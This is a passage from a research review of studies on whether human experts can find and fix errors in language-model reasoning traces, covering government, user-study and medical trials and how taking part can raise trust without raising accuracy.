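Criticality also had advantages unrelated to editing. It links claims to exact passages in the report and ends with a summary of the recommendation, trade-offs and evidence. A participant could have used that summary to write a better rationale without editing the reasoning. A version of Criticality with editing switched off would have been a more informative comparison than ChatGPT.

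### Civil servants

No published trial seems to have measured answer quality after policy analysts or civil servants edited a model's reasoning trace. Most trials in government test something broader. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised trial of the value of having AI for document and data tasks, with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found that almost two-thirds of users thought the tool useful for basic administration, and that its value for complex work was limited. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, de Silva and colleagues (2026) plan to give officials in Sri Lanka a platform for finding research. According to the AEA RCT Registry, their main outcomes are attitudes, perceptions, reported practice and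 use of the platform, so the results won't show whether policies improved.

Consult comes closest to expert editing of model reasoning, because civil servants can change an intermediate step that the rest of its work depends on. The software first proposes a list of themes, and the policy team can add, merge, split or reword them before a model sorts the responses by theme. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Consult Evaluation* with Scottish Government staff working on the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four experts revised the themes, and six then checked how Consult had sorted the responses.

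The experts wanted a say in the themes but found the work slow and mentally demanding. Reviewers checking the results marked 14% of responses as containing something the experts' revised list didn't cover, and later realised that most of these missing themes had been on Consult's longer initial list. Makinson and colleagues did not sort the same responses with the original themes, so it is unknown whether the experts' revisions improved the results.

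The researchers measured the effect of correcting the sorting. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. On most questions, themes moved by less than one place on average. But on the question they use as an illustration, the corrections changed which theme appeared to be the public's main concern. Consult's most common theme fell from 318 responses to 250, and its second most common rose from 277 to 329.

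In the larger evaluation of the disability benefits consultation, reviewers left 73% of Consult's results unchanged, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 65%. The Incubator for AI, which built Consult, concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. The design favours this result because every reviewer started from Consult's suggestions and changed some of them. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of responses unchanged, they will both leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time, so some disagreement between them is expected. Reviewers may also have accepted suggestions they wouldn't have made themselves, especially as they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response.

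None of these trials counted how many right answers the corrections made wrong. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026) did, although fixed software rules made the changes instead of experts. It used 600 tasks about organisational policies, with reference answers. The rules changed the model's decision on 401 tasks. They corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced one wrong decision with another in the remaining 83. Overall accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from the 150 tasks about detecting conflicts, where accuracy rose by 59.3 points. On the other 450 tasks, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%.

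## User studies: finding errors, making edits and feeling confident

An expert can't correct a faulty step without first finding it. Most of the experiments with simulated experts made this easy by giving the editor the correct answer. A person has to find the error by reading the trace, and how often they succeed limits the repair rate. Suppose correcting the faulty step fixes a wrong answer 70% of the time. An analyst who finds 85% of the faulty steps will repair about 60% of the wrong answers, while one who finds 66% will repair about 46%.

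### Finding the faulty step

Both of those detection rates come from an experiment with undergraduates. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students at two US universities check solutions to school arithmetic problems. (This is a different team from the one behind Deep Interaction.) Each student reviewed ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. They had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student used one of four displays:

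- **Plain text** set out the steps in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Highlighted steps** appeared one at a time, with a colour for each quantity.
- **Pseudo-code** turned each step into a line of simple code.
- **A graph** showed the quantities as boxes and the calculations as lines between them.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
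| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance.

The first column is hard to interpret, because a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The second column is better evidence, since a student is unlikely to name the right step by guessing. But the interactive displays also included a summary of the problem, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature helped. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, step-finding and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints. The separate comparisons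 with plain text don't have this problem.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about plain text. They prompted GPT-5 to present its reasoning in six formats and recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some of which contained a planted error. A false alarm means reporting an error in a version without one.

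| Format | Faulty steps found | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain steps, but slightly more of them preferred a plan followed by a solution to plain steps. They most often chose the series of subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, although it had the highest false-alarm rate.

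The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways, while Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote. A plan or template gives the reader something extra to check, but a graph of the existing steps doesn't.

The exact ranking of the six formats deserves little weight. Each participant judged each format once, so each format received at most 50 judgments, split between sound and faulty versions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of three answers. Participants could also have spotted an error by comparing the six versions of the same problem, which an expert with a single trace can't do.

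False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose 95 of every 100 traces are sound and readers do as well as Lim and colleagues' participants. They would find about 5 real errors with either format, but would raise about 7 false alarms with plain steps and about 20 with the series of subproblems. A false alarm does no harm if the expert looks again and leaves the step alone, but some will lead to edits that damage a correct answer.

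Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. An expert who wants to check only the steps the answer depends on may therefore have trouble identifying them by reading.

These results are hard to apply to professionals, who could detect errors at higher or lower rates than the students did. A student checking arithmetic has all the necessary information in the question, but line 4 of the loan trace looks wrong only to someone who has read the agreement. Zhou and colleagues also used solutions with four to seven steps, far fewer than many real traces have. But a banker knows that add-backs often cause trouble and might check them first.

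### Software that points to errors

Software could narrow the search for errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier statements each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results and translates the reasoning into formal logic to test whether each step follows from the ones before it. Suspect steps appear in red on a diagram, with lines to the later steps that rely on them.

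The logic test treats an unstated assumption as an error. It might therefore flag line 4 of the loan trace, since the first three lines don't include the assumption that the borrower may add back the one-off cost. But it would probably flag sound steps too. On 13 long traces whose errors people had marked, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

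Chen and colleagues argue that extra flags are better than missed errors, because a missed error can send the user back to search the whole trace. This makes sense for a reader who checks every flag, but an expert in a hurry who trusts the flags would rewrite a lot of sound reasoning.

Sixteen people from a university tried ReasonDiag on two traces. One trace took 97 steps to reach a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. A mathematics student followed the red lines back from that answer to a subtraction where the model wrote that it must borrow from the thousands column but didn't reduce the thousands digit. An analyst would search backward in the same way from "complies" to line 4.

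Participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors participants found or compare them with people reading plain text, so the rating shows only that participants liked the tool. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Others wanted to correct the trace, which ReasonDiag doesn't let them do. Chen and colleagues have not tested ReasonDiag on legal argument, where a suspect step may be debatable rather than false.

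### When people make the edits

An edit can also make things worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) let people edit the plans of an AI agent that handled simulated everyday tasks, such as making credit card payments and booking flights. The agent turns each step into actions, so changing the plan can change the result, even though a plan isn't a reasoning trace. Of the study's 248 crowd workers, 121 could edit the plans, and 104 of those changed at least one.

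Three of the six plans were already perfect, and editing lowered the average quality of all three. Of the three flawed plans, editing made one worse, had no clear effect on another and improved the last. The plan that improved had a step that combined two actions, which caused the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. On one task with a perfect plan, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it.

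Over all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Half of the tasks started with a perfect plan, which editing could only leave unchanged or make worse. But people who edit a good model's work are in a similar position, because most of what they read is already right. He and colleagues also excluded four participants who had each produced more than three poor plans, so the true drop may have been slightly larger. Professionals working in their own field might do less damage than crowd workers, but we can't tell from this study.

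Editing the plans did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the agent. He et al. also report that taking part in planning and execution was mentally demanding and made participants less confident in their decisions.

### Hippo and the feeling of control

Users reported more confidence with Hippo. Pang and colleagues gave 16 people two everyday dilemmas, along with reasoning about each that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and participants could edit. For one dilemma, participants saw the reasoning as plain text. For the other, Hippo arranged it as a tree and paused to ask for their input. The dilemmas were whether to step in when fiercely independent parents can no longer manage their money, and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food and using your things without asking.

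Afterwards, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings, with the p-value for each difference. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Clarity of the layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
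| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |

The rise in confidence is only just significant. Testing nine statements makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance, and a strict correction for this would leave only the first two results significant. Sixteen people are enough to detect large differences but not small ones, so the study doesn't show that satisfaction stayed the same.

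Because both interfaces allowed editing, the comparison can't isolate the effect of editing. Participants rarely changed a step unless Hippo prompted them with a question. In the plain-text interface, only four added their own experiences or opinions, while the others deleted text or made no edits. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Another thought the reasoning made sense and saw nothing to change.

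The system's questions therefore largely determined where people intervened. Hippo's questions cover topics like the user's preferences and personal experience, which suits a dilemma about a friend. In the loan case, there might be a question about how much risk the bank will accept but none about line 4. A tool for experts would need questions about the steps most likely to be wrong.

Hippo had no consistent effect on participants' caution. Seven felt more cautious about the final response than with plain text, seven felt less cautious, and two felt the same. One of the less cautious participants spent longer on the reasoning with Hippo and so trusted the response to reflect their feedback. Another participant no longer needed the response, because going through the reasoning was enough to reach a decision.

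Pang and colleagues did not measure accuracy and do not claim that the feedback improved it. Their evidence is about how people felt, as are the 15 paper authors' ratings of editing and the fact-checkers' preference for Co-FactChecker.

### How taking part can raise trust without raising accuracy

Suppose a system like Hippo pauses after line 3 of the loan trace and asks whether the restructuring cost is likely to recur. The analyst correctly answers that it isn't. The model then writes that, because the analyst has confirmed the cost is a one-off, earnings are 140 and the borrower complies.

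The analyst has now spent several minutes on the reasoning and can see their own knowledge in the conclusion. Both make the answer feel more reliable, though they have no bearing on whether the agreement allows the add-back. The model would have answered "complies" without the analyst's help. Its answer may even seem to confirm the analyst's view independently, when the model has only repeated what the analyst told it.

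Something similar may have happened with Hippo. One participant mentioned that a friend tended to gaslight people. The participant was excited when the final advice covered what to do if that happened. The advice was more personal, but not necessarily better. Pang and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards a harmful result and become more confident in it.

Confidence can also rise because the expert has fixed a real mistake. To tell the difference, researchers need to measure accuracy and confidence on the same answers and check whether people become more confident in answers that remain wrong.

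Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of test on reading a trace, but not on editing one. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves.

The group that saw DeepSeek-R1's trace accepted 75.0% of the correct answers, compared with 60.4% in the group that saw only the answer. Both groups accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. In these figures, the trace increased acceptance only for correct answers, although the paper's abstract says that traces increase it whether or not the answer is correct.

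More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They believed 86.7% of those answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, little better than chance. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they believed 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so this doesn't prove that a convincing trace misled them.

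Stated trust can also change without affecting what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model and their confidence did not change significantly. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace recording which answers people accept.

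### Accuracy among doctors

Two recent experiments measured how AI advice affected the accuracy of practising doctors. Both show how professionals respond to an answer that comes with support, though neither involved editing.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, look at a model's answer and its sources, and then answer again. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones (4%), which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group answered twice without the model, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question a second time.

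The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it.

Perceived support mattered just as much when the model was right. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% of the time if they didn't. The physicians decided what counted as support, and some may have judged a source more generously because the answer had already convinced them. Even so, the result suggests that correcting only the clause number in the loan trace could make the next reader more likely to accept the wrong answer.

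In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who received a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

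Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. GPT-4's diagnoses were also right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% compared with 75%). The benefit of step-by-step explanations remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, though this excluded many cases where advice could have made a difference.

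### When better reasons are useful in themselves

Supporters of editing can reply that a correct answer isn't always enough. Even if the model correctly reports a breach, the borrower will want to know which promise it broke, the bank's credit committee may want to check the wording, and a court may have to check it later. With the right clause number, each of them can find the cap and check the bank's conclusion.

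A financial analyst who used Hippo to think through a possible acquisition found it useful for this kind of checking. "I'm focused on how diligently we can review the logic behind the decision," the analyst told Pang and colleagues. The analyst said a bare list of pros and cons would only raise the question of why.

This is a good argument for editing, provided that the reasons are true and the decision rests on them. If the model took its answer straight from the question, the edited trace doesn't record how the model reached that answer. The trace can still serve as the bank's explanation if the analyst has checked every line and is willing to defend it. The bank should then present the reasons as the analyst's own and keep the original trace. Otherwise, a reviewer couldn't tell that the model had added back the restructuring cost, and might trust the model too much on the next loan.

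The physicians' response to wrong answers that appeared to have support suggests that better-written reasons can also make review harder. People reviewing a decision need reasons that help them find any mistakes. Palod and colleagues had one group read arguments for and against each answer. That group accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, and still accepted more of the right ones than people who saw only the answer.

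An analyst could edit the loan trace similarly. After correcting line 4, they could add that lenders often let borrowers add back one-off costs, that doing so here would give a ratio of 3.43, and that the agreement's definition of earnings rules this out. The credit committee would then know that the decision depends on that definition and could read it before calling the borrower.
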